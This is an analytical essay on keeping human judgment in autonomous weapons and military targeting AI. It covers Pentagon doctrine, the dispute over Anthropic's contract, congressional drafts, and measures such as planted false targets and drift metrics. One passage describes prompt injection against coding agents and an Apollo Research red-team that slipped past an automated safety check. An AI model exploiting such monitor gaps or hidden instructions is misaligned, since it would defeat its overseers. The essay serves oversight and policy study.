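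Aborting does work for many attack drones. If a drone aborts after losing its link, its owner loses a few hundred dollars and perhaps a chance to hit a truck. That missed chance can matter a great deal to soldiers if the truck is carrying shells that will be fired at them. Even so, an army that lets such a drone search for targets cannot argue, as a ship's captain can, that it has no safe way to pause, because it has one and has decided that the loss is too great.

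The main difference between software agents and weapons is how much their users can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible. A programmer can let an agent run and correct it afterwards because most of its errors can be fixed. With a weapon, the action that most needs checking is nearly always irreversible, so an operator's ability to interrupt can replace approval only if the operator interrupts before impact.

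War also differs from driving because an enemy is trying to make the machine fail. Roadworks and power cuts cause problems for a Waymo by accident, whereas Russia uses jammers and striped trucks to make drones fail. Coding agents are closer to weapons here, since attackers hide malicious instructions in web pages and files. When Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked Anthropic's automatic check with synthetic examples, the check missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after engineers had strengthened it. The engineers could do that because Apollo had shown them attacks that worked, whereas an enemy who finds a paint pattern that fools a drone will keep it secret for as long as possible.

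## How doctrine, contracts and law move the line

A defence ministry can replace human approval with an automatic check by revising its doctrine, signing a contract or asking for a new law, and only the last of these has to happen in public. Someone with authority decides on the new wording, so such changes are deliberate rather than drift. Anthropic told its users when it made a similar change in its coding agent, replacing permission prompts with an automatic check as the default. But people outside a ministry may hear about its decision months later and never see the text.

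### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the US armed services' handbook for choosing targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the results. Bloomberg reported the change on 25 June from internal documents, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), an article in a Beninese newspaper, summarised that report. The earlier procedures are based on a human operator initiating every action. The new version describes systems in which AI could start certain steps of the process while a person supervises. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, quotes the key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

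How much this changes depends on which actions AI may initiate. American doctrine divides an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix (pinpoint its location), track, target, engage and assess. The table gives hypothetical examples for four of these steps.

| Step | What AI might initiate | What happens if the person monitoring does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sending a reconnaissance drone to look at a road | The drone takes pictures |
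| Track | Assigning a second drone to follow a truck | The truck stays in view |
| Target | Choosing a weapon and asking for approval | Nobody attacks, and the truck may escape |
| Engage | Launching the weapon | The weapon hits the truck |

The first two examples are faster reconnaissance, and the third is still consent mode. Only the fourth would replace consent with a veto. The quoted phrase could describe any of the four, though Wondrasek thinks it ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger.

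The new edition has not been published, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work and took account of lessons from military operations and progress in AI. Another official said that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders control every engagement. This may well be true of the tools now in use, but the statement does not address what the doctrine would allow for later ones.

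According to Wondrasek, the text also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas", but offers no ethical guidelines. Its material on reducing harm to civilians appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Wondrasek gives an estimate of 120 children killed. A CNN report carried by ABC 17 News cites Iranian state media for a death toll of at least 168 children, and says some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI was partly at fault.

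Doctrine cannot put a new weapon into service. A drone that selects its own targets would still need senior review under Directive 3000.09, whatever the targeting handbook allows. Commanders may also depart from doctrine in exceptional circumstances. Doctrine affects practice more slowly, as officers learn from it what a normal attack looks like. The legal duty to notify Congress covers changes to the directive but not to the handbook, so a change in who starts an attack can spread through training courses without formal notice to legislators.

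### The dispute over "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. A supplier that accepts this wording cannot forbid a use that the law permits. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks, refused to drop the bans in its own terms on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

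In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital and said that fully autonomous ones might also prove necessary. He argued that current AI models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve reliability. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely, so Anthropic's limit arguably left room for a weapon in veto mode.

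The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a supplier will not object in the middle of a battle. In the Pentagon's view, existing law and policy already set the limits.

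The law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but, according to ABC 17 News, places no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the steps leading to a strike. Most of the specific American limits are in Directive 3000.09, which is policy rather than law. A use that violates the directive could therefore still be lawful, and an "any lawful use" contract would then allow it.

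Anthropic's position has weaknesses too. The drones that search for targets in Ukraine run small vision networks on cheap onboard computers, so a large language model is unlikely to control them. Headquarters are much more likely to use one to analyse intelligence and propose targets. Wondrasek reports that the Maven Smart System used Claude this way in the war against Iran. The company had therefore excluded an unlikely use of its product while permitting a common one, in which officers may approve long lists of targets too quickly. It would also have struggled to check what customers did on a classified network.

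Talks failed on 27 February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. The designation went much further than declining to buy, since it also pressured other military contractors to drop Anthropic. The company sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered that case. Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI.

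The government has since broadened its approach to suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, notes that June's presidential memorandum directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. A supplier that wants to keep its own restriction on weapons may now have to consider the effect on its other government contracts.

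### Contracts that refer to the directive

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The wording it published permits all lawful purposes, but says the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Google reached an agreement in April. According to press reports, the agreement says the company's AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

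How far either clause limits autonomous weapons depends on other documents. According to Horowitz, a commander may already meet the directive's standard of human judgment by sending out a weapon that finds its own targets. If department policy does not require human control in such a case, OpenAI's clause does not exclude that use. The word "appropriate" in Google's reported wording creates the same difficulty.

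A second problem is that the Pentagon, which is a party to the contract, also writes the directive. Suppose the directive requires senior review for a drone that searches for vehicles, and the Pentagon then revises it to exempt such drones. The next table shows what four kinds of contract would require of the Pentagon if it wanted to use a company's AI in the drone.

| Wording of the contract | Before the revision | After the revision |
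|---|---|---|
| No fully autonomous weapons | Cannot use it | Cannot use it |
| Must follow the directive, as amended | Needs senior review | Needs no review |
| Must follow the directive of January 2023 | Needs senior review | Still needs senior review |
| Any lawful use | Needs no review under the contract | Needs no review under the contract |

In the second row, the customer loosens the contract without renegotiating it, and the supplier may not notice. OpenAI says its agreement avoids this because it refers to the policies in force at the time of signing, as in the third row. This would protect against a later revision if the contract as a whole supports OpenAI's reading. But Pentagon staff would follow the new directive in their daily work, so someone at the company would have to notice the difference and object. As a technical safeguard, OpenAI provides its models only through the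 cloud, which it says prevents them from running on board a weapon. This would stop them from guiding a drone that has lost its link, but not necessarily one that still has it.

Anthropic's wording, in the first row, applies even if the Pentagon changes its directive. The disadvantage is that the company alone decides what "fully autonomous" means and when to change the limit. A company under commercial pressure could drop the limit as easily as a ministry could rewrite a policy.

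American leaders have promised that people will decide. Good Morning America (2026) quotes Trump telling *Time* magazine in April that he "wouldn't allow AI to do it". Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". These statements commit the speakers politically but do not change any contract, and they leave open whether an operator in veto mode who fails to press stop has made a decision.

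### What Congress would write into law

A statute can keep a limit in force even if the Pentagon wants to rewrite its policy. Congress sets military policy through a defence authorisation bill, which it passes almost every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the main text.

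The draft would make the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment part of the law, along with its review process. It would also require weapons and military AI systems to:

- let human operators supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an operation, and fail-safes that allow manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

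Read literally, the first two requirements are stricter than the directive. A drone without a radio, such as the later V2U, would fail both, because nobody can supervise it or take manual control of it. It is less clear whether a lock-on drone passes if it has a link at launch but loses it during the dive. If the rule applies to the design, the drone passes, but if it applies to every second of flight, the drone fails, and so do many ordinary missiles. Lawmakers or the Pentagon would have to say which they mean.

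The record-keeping requirement would be hard to meet for a weapon that destroys itself. An attack drone would have to transmit its last pictures and the software's score for the target before impact, which is impossible if an enemy is jamming it. The records would still be valuable for air defences and for software at headquarters, where they would show why the machine proposed a target. To show whether an operator judged the target, they would also need to include what was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it.

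The committee also wants a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Data on near misses is what research on air defence lacks most. With enough reports, investigators could compare vetoes that worked with those that came too late. But crews would have to report their own mistakes, and may not if they expect a reprimand.

Much of the draft favours autonomous weapons. It endorses them in general and directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its firmest prohibition is against using AI in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly that would write the 2023 directive into law. The committee's text includes substantial parts of a related bill that Kelly introduced with a member of the House. If this becomes law, the Pentagon could rewrite the directive but could not drop the review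 process. The phrase about appropriate judgment would be as vague in the statute as it is in the directive.

The directive does not address software that helps a headquarters choose targets, but the House Armed Services Committee has sought to. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the committee's version of the legislation would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on using force. The examples include operational planning, developing targets, choosing munitions for them and recommending an attack.

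Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said human planners with different expertise check one another's work, whereas an AI planner's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but worries that Congress would be slow to relax the restrictions as the software improves. The House approach fits the evidence on workload better than a rule about weapons alone. If an officer approves 200 proposed targets in half an hour, the missile that hits one may be strictly semi-autonomous, but the software has still done much of the choosing. But "materially influence" could cover a weather forecast, so the Pentagon would need to define it.

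The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In a statement on the vote, *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson promotes the bill as a way to maintain the world's most lethal force. Both chambers must still agree on one text. The House Armed Services Committee's undated page of bill documents, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, lists no compromise with the Senate, so the rules on human judgment and on targeting software appear to remain proposals. Negotiators often drop or soften provisions that only one chamber wants, and these two sets of rules overlap only in part.

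### Fewer testers and a new command

A requirement to test weapons has little effect without people to do the testing. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, arguing that some of its work was redundant and not required by law.

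If the office lost two-thirds of its money while the number of autonomous weapons doubled, it would have a sixth as much for each weapon. The armed services also do their own testing, so the total effort would fall by less. But the office is independent of the services, which want their projects to succeed and may pass over awkward findings, as the Army did after its 2006 Patriot trial. Congress can restore the money only in the appropriations bill, so it could pass the new testing duty in a separate bill without funding it.

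The Pentagon is building an organisation to field these weapons faster. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable set out in a memorandum of 30 November. The Pentagon is to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command is to begin limited operations by 1 October 2027.

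A new combatant command of this kind needs authorisation by law. If legislation does not arrive, according to the memorandum, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could therefore give the new headquarters some of its intended functions before Congress agrees to them. Legislators may object, since Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. But they do not oppose the idea itself, and the Senate committee's draft would create its own robotics command, responsible for joint training and doctrine and for how units use the weapons.

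The memorandum describes the command's mission as building affordable uncrewed weapons rapidly and in large numbers. A headquarters that Washington judges by how many drones it fields will have a reason to prefer doctrine that needs fewer operators per drone. Other officials would still conduct senior review, which would limit this conflict of interest but not remove it, because many important settings and tactics never reach those officials.

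The new command could also improve human supervision. The memorandum orders the services to set up career fields for robotics, which could keep drone operators in the job long enough to become competent. The Army seldom managed this with Patriot crews. Whether drone operators become competent will depend on what they are rewarded for in training.

Supporters of faster adoption point to America's rivals. Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, told Schogol of the news site Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want AI to replace people in war, while the US military does not use it that way. His example was a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. Such a weapon would react quickly, as a land mine does, but it would endanger its own side because it would shoot at anything that moves. The comparison with rivals is a better argument for defending against such weapons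 than for copying them.

### Did air defence make a smaller human role normal?

Doctrine and law can change a threshold in a day, but Bode and Watts think practice had already moved it over decades. Ingvild Bode and another political scientist, Hendrik Huelss, had argued in 2018 that norms can emerge from what organisations repeatedly do, as well as from public debate. Applied to air defence, the argument is that engineers hand one task after another to the computer, and crews learn the new division of work as the ordinary way to do the job. On this account, when officials must decide how much human judgment is appropriate, they look to weapons already in service. New weapons then have to meet only that standard, even if they do something quite different from those already in service.

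Patriot is good evidence for the second step, because its crews came to rely on an automatic mode that the Army had first told them not to use. The third step appears in current debates. For example, Horowitz compares future computer-vision missiles with today's radar-guided ones, and delegations in Geneva ask to exempt existing weapons from new rules.

Critics of this argument can reply that militaries chose automatic modes mainly for missiles too fast for a person to judge, and put limits on those modes. After the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, the Army tightened the limits and gave people a larger formal role. If practice only ever lowered the standard, the Army would probably have accepted the accidents as normal and left the modes alone.

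The reply also offers a simpler explanation for the newest weapons. Jamming would have given Ukrainian and Russian engineers a reason to build drones that attack without a link to an operator even if the Phalanx had never existed. Israel's Harpy, which hunts for targets, dates from the early 1990s, so such weapons hardly came at the end of a long period of habituation.

Neither side's evidence is decisive. The Army's new rules show what commanders wanted, but the 2006 trial suggests that crews kept making the same errors. Citing a precedent also does not show that it caused the decision, because an official who already wants a new missile will naturally mention an old one that resembles it. The thesis is a convincing account of how a vague word like "appropriate" acquires a meaning, but a much less convincing explanation of why armies build drones that search for targets.

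The two accounts lead to different predictions about slow targets. If militaries use automatic modes only because time is short, crews should return to consent mode when they have minutes to decide, as with a single slow drone. If a reduced human role has become normal, crews will leave the automatic mode on even then. Researchers could tell which is happening from logs that record the mode, target type and time available for each engagement. They would have to separate single drones from swarms, which leave far less time for each decision.

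An experiment could test whether the habit spreads to other weapons. Researchers could have half of a group of officers, chosen at random, read about the automatic modes of ships and Patriot batteries, then ask the whole group how much human approval a drone attacking ground vehicles should need. If the officers who had done the reading accepted less approval than the others, that would show that precedent has some effect on judgment, though a single reading could not reproduce the effect of a career spent working with such weapons.

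The drafting papers of the April doctrine would be more direct evidence. The Joint Staff says the revision reflects lessons from operations, though it has not said which ones. This means some practice came before the rule, as Bode and Watts would expect. If the drafters justified AI-initiated actions by citing decades of automatic air defence, the thesis would gain a strong example, but if they cited the number of targets in Iran or jamming in Ukraine, the simpler explanation would be better.

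## What holds a limit in place

Armies can try to keep the use of a weapon within its official class by restricting the weapon, helping the people who supervise it, or measuring what they do. Researchers have tested few of these measures on weapon crews, so much of the evidence comes from airports, flight simulators and air traffic control.

### Limits built into the weapon

A drone built to switch itself off after ten minutes will do so even if its crew are tired or overworked. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), written jointly with the ICRC, recommends limits on target types, area, duration and the weapon's effects, along with a fail-safe, such as self-destruction, for a weapon that strays outside them. It is harder to predict what a weapon will hit when it searches a larger area or for longer. The recommendations draw on existing weapons and a workshop discussion of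 fictional attacks. The reasoning is convincing, but no trial shows how many wrong attacks such limits prevent.

A limit on target types works best for objects that civilians never use. Even then, as SIPRI points out, a target's legal protection can change while its shape stays the same, for example when a tank crew surrenders. A strict limit also excludes important targets. An army that let its drones search only for tanks, missiles and warships would still need pilots to attack supply trucks, a main target in Ukraine.

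A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from a fault but does not make the fault less likely. It has to apply to the whole mission rather than to each drone, because a swarm of fifty one-way drones can make the same mistake fifty times even though each attacks only once. On a ship under missile attack, a cap of three could stop the defences while a fourth missile is on its way.

An approval can also expire. The tank formation that could scatter over 140 square kilometres in 20 minutes could cover only about 9 square kilometres in five minutes, so a five-minute approval keeps the commander's choice of target fairly precise. But a drone that takes 20 minutes to arrive needs a working link to get a new approval.

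Time limits are easier to enforce under jamming than area limits. A drone without satellite navigation may cross a boundary without detecting it, but its clock still works. At 25 metres per second in still air, a ten-minute timer also keeps the drone within 15 kilometres of where it started.

A safe lost-link default, such as flying home, reduces the number of attacks. In the earlier hypothetical, where 60 of 100 drones lost contact, attacks would fall from 70 to 40. If a technician at the front can change the default from "return" to "search", the limit depends on the unit's discipline. Requiring a senior officer's digital key would make the default harder to change, but would also delay a unit with a good reason to change it.

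### Ten minutes or twelve hours

Suppose a commander can approve a drone to search for military trucks and attack one, either within 4 square kilometres for 10 minutes or within 400 square kilometres for 12 hours. The drone flies at 25 metres per second, and its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide. It passes one civilian vehicle for every two square kilometres it searches, and its software mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones.

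| | 10 minutes, 4 km² | 12 hours, 400 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Size, if square | 2 km by 2 km | 20 km by 20 km |
| Area the drone can search | 3 km² | 216 km² |
| Civilian vehicles it passes | 1 or 2 | 108 |
| Chance of mistaking at least one for a target | About 7% | Over 99% |
| Distance from which a car at 30 km/h could arrive | 5 km | 360 km |

The last two chances hold only if the drone does not find a real target first and its errors are independent. Few small drones can fly for 12 hours, but a larger aircraft or a relay of small ones could.

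With the smaller approval, the commander can survey the whole area with a reconnaissance drone just before the attack, watch the roads leading into it and check where friendly troops are. If there are no civilian vehicles nearby, the risk falls well below 7 per cent. With the larger approval, the commander can expect buses, farm vehicles and perhaps an evacuation during the day, but cannot know which roads they will be on when the drone passes. Soldiers may also surrender, or friendly troops may advance into the area.

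More targets escape under the smaller approval. A truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour can cross the square in four minutes, and the drone cannot search all of it in ten minutes. Covering the larger area for the full 12 hours would take 7,200 of the smaller approvals. At a minute each, they would occupy ten officers for a 12-hour shift without a break.

The right limit also depends on the surroundings, since 400 square kilometres of empty sea may be more predictable than one street. SIPRI therefore recommends combining limits on the weapon with control over its surroundings, such as exclusion zones and warnings. But similar measures for land mines, such as fences and signs, did not do enough to protect civilians.

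### More people, shorter shifts and harder training

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, two robotics researchers cited by SIPRI, proposed a formula for safe staffing:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

One staffing standard requires three people for one drone with one payload, and 21 for ten such drones. Ukrainian attack drone crews of three to six already meet it, but applying it to a swarm would remove most of the reason for using a swarm. For target lists, a limit on decisions per person would work better. An officer who needs a minute to check each target, and who should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, can check 42 an hour. If targets arrive faster than that, the unit has to find more officers or attack fewer targets.

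The length of operators' shifts also matters. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study in which airport X-ray screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. Airports commonly move screeners to another job after about 20 minutes. An air defence crew could do the same if it had other jobs to rotate through, but each new operator would have to catch up on the situation.

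Hawley's team tried coaching a Patriot unit on difficult cases, and it worked well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends training with cases in which the software is known to be wrong, and adds that overriding the software should not damage anyone's career. That would be hard to ensure in a unit that commanders judge by how many targets it hits.

Operators may also handle automation failures better if the software leaves them more to do. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested people on simulated air traffic control. When the automation missed a conflict between aircraft, people working with less automation resolved it faster than those working with more. The result supports keeping operators involved in routine work, even though their involvement slows that work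 down. It is weaker support for occasional manual drills, because the faster group was using less automation when the conflict was missed.

### Planted false targets

Airports use a system called threat image projection to test whether screeners are paying attention. It adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who notices the threat presses a button, learns that it was fictional and checks the bag again without the added picture. The system records each hit and miss.

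Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added threat images to 2.9 per cent of bags. About 100 tests per screener gave a score consistent enough for a first indication of performance, as long as the images were hard enough. A score reliable enough to justify sending a screener for retraining required about 214 tests on average.

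Screeners who scored higher on the planted threats also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. The planted threats were therefore a useful measure of attention, although they were easier to spot than the real items, of which screeners caught 79 per cent on average. Buser and colleagues did not test whether planting threats makes screeners more alert, but it may, because people tend to miss things they rarely see.

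An army could plant known errors in a target list, such as an ambulance labelled as a supply truck, and block the strike if the officer approved one. Anthropic's test of programmers worked in much the same way. At the airport's rate, a list of 200 targets would contain about six planted errors. An officer who checked one such list every half hour would reach 100 tests in under nine hours, and the tests would take about 3 per cent of the officer's time. A drone pilot who attacked ten targets a day would need almost a year to reach 100.

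The greater problem with planted targets is the danger they add. When an officer approves a fictional target, only the blocking software prevents a real strike, whereas an airport screener can miss a fictional bomb without consequence. Operators with seven seconds to decide may also hesitate over a real missile if they suspect it is a test. Planted targets are therefore suitable for headquarters that have minutes to decide, but missile defence crews should face them only in simulators.

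A good test must also count correct targets that officers reject. The airport's system had no usable record of false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's rules on human oversight, warns that pressure to avoid automation bias could lead people to overcorrect. An officer who overcorrects may reject a correct target and let a missile launcher escape.

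Inspectors could check for human oversight with a checklist, but it can confirm little more than that an operator has had training and has a stop button. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a more demanding live test, in which people supervise a system for a set time while testers see whether they notice and correct its errors. The checklist is cheaper, but a weapon crew could pass it with an operator who is merely present at the controls. That crew would probably fail the live test.

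### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation does more when the operator is struggling and less when they are coping. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested it on 16 young adults who supervised a simulated drone and ground robot in five-minute missions. Among other tasks, participants had to notice when a symbol moved on a map.

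In the "static" condition, software began identifying targets for everyone halfway through the mission. In the "adaptive" condition, it did so only for people who had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. Participants then noticed 57.8 per cent of changes in the adaptive condition, 42.9 per cent in the static one and 22.6 per cent with no automation. They also rated their workload lowest in the adaptive condition.

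The gap between the static and adaptive conditions is puzzling, because participants received nearly the same help in both. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the software came on at the same point as in the static condition, and in the other 4 it stayed off. The experiment is good evidence that automation can free people's attention, but weak evidence that adapting it to the person adds much.

The task the software took over also matters. Parasuraman and colleagues had it identify targets. In a real weapon, that would leave identification to the machine just when the operator had the least attention to spare for checking it. Having the software take over flying or navigation instead would help the operator without weakening their control over the choice of target.

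Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared automation that took over a task by itself with automation that first needed the pilot's agreement. The 24 US Army aviators in their simulation understood the situation better and relied on the automation more appropriately when it needed their agreement. This supports requiring consent, but a missile defence crew may not have time to give it.

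In the same experiment, the aviators' workload rose and their understanding fell when displays explained what the automation was doing and why. Adding information to a screen can therefore make supervision worse. Vogl and colleagues recommend simpler displays, with explanations available when needed. An officer judging a proposed target needs more explanation than a pilot handing over a routine task, though, and every weapon crew needs to know which mode the system is in.

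### Five ways to measure drift

An army could look for drift by tracking a few figures for each unit, but each of them can mislead.

| Figure | Possible sign of drift | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of engagements in each mode | More use of veto mode | Faster or larger attacks |
| Median review time | Shorter reviews | Better displays or clearer targets |
| Rejection rate | Fewer rejections | More accurate software |
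| Time from last human decision to impact | Longer gaps | Longer flights to fixed targets |
| Software changes since the last review | Many changes | Minor repairs |

Suppose software proposes 200 targets, 20 of them wrong, and an officer catches 80 per cent of the errors. The officer rejects 16 targets, or 8 per cent. If better software cuts the errors to four, an equally careful officer will reject about three. With the original software, an officer who has almost stopped checking and catches only 16 per cent of the 20 errors will also reject about three. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, and the simplest way to tell the two officers apart is to plant errors and see how many each catches.

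Median review time has a similar weakness. The officer who hurries through the clear targets to save time for the doubtful ones has a median of three seconds, which looks like rubber-stamping. The army would need to see the full range of times alongside the difficulty of each target. It would also have to watch for officers who leave a picture open for ten seconds without looking at it because they know someone is timing them.

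The time from the last human decision to impact is harder to fake, but a drone that has lost its link cannot transmit it. Investigators would then need a recorder that survives the explosion, or video from another drone. The number of software changes matters less than their content, because retraining one recognition network can change a weapon's behaviour more than 50 small repairs would.

A single measurement is not enough either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's (2018) study of Kentucky judges, who changed their decisions in response to a risk-scoring tool but later drifted back towards their old habits. A study of only their first months with the tool would have missed that return.

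### What militaries record

None of the militaries discussed so far appears to publish any of these five figures regularly, though they have some of the raw data. The *Vincennes* had recorded its Aegis data, for example, so investigators could establish that Iran Air 655 was climbing. But outsiders have neither error counts from the 2006 Patriot trial nor review logs for Lavender, and the annual reports to the US Congress do not cover how long crews think before firing. The near-miss database proposed in the Senate would come closer to providing this information.

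Ukraine has an unusually large record of attacks. Drone units submit video of their strikes, and for confirmed hits the government awards points that units can exchange for equipment. CSIS notes that Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, also carries live video with AI analysis. Analysts could use such footage to see what drones hit and, in some cases, how long the pilot watched a target before locking on.

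The footage that units submit would be a biased sample, because they have little reason to include attacks that pilots called off. The recording may also end when the link fails, unless a second drone is filming. A system that rewards confirmed hits also gives pilots a reason to attack when they are in doubt.

Some officers want better records of AI-recommended strikes. In 2026, The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, published a proposed procedure for when a commander has 90 seconds to decide. The operator would read out the software's recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and any concerns about its data. Risky strikes would need a second person's approval, and the unit would keep a record for later review. According to the proposal, Australia has not published an operational standard for such decisions. The procedure is untested, and a second approval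 could easily use up much of the 90 seconds.

Publishing the figures could let an enemy learn how many targets it takes to overload a crew. Publishing only yearly averages, or reporting to legislators in secret, would reduce that risk. The annual review of Directive 3000.09 that the White House has ordered would be a convenient time to collect the figures.

### Whether command software should count as a weapon

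Limits on a drone may not cover a targeting decision made elsewhere. Suppose software at a headquarters finds a truck in reconnaissance video, chooses it as a target and sends a drone to its coordinates without human approval. Neither the software nor the drone seems to be an autonomous weapon on its own, because the software carries no explosives and the drone only flies to a fixed point, but together they select and attack a target.

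CSIS proposes closing this gap by defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands weapons. Just Security describes a similar problem with AI agents that can plan and carry out a series of actions, because it is unclear which of the Pentagon's classes they belong in. Both points make sense if autonomy is moving from individual weapons to the networks that control them.

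The main objection is that senior officials would have too much to review. CSIS also says that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That is much broader than its own definition, and might include software that plans drone routes or sorts intelligence reports. Ten such programs, each updated every two weeks, would produce 260 updates a year, or about one per working day. If three senior officials had to sign each update, they might soon approve software as automatically as an overloaded officer approves targets.

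The directive already requires a new review only after a substantial change, which would reduce the number of reviews. Reviewing only software that can order an attack without human approval would reduce the number much further. But that rule would leave out programs that propose targets for people to approve, which can lead to 200 approvals in half an hour.

A workable compromise would reserve senior review for software that can order attacks by itself and use planted errors and audits of review times for software that only proposes them. Both measures would slow the Pentagon somewhat, the first because it would wait for signatures and the second because officers would check targets more carefully. CSIS wants faster adoption, but it also calls for systematic evaluation after missions, which could supply much of the data for the audits. The Pentagon would have to send a target-proposing program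 for senior review before switching it from consent mode to veto mode.
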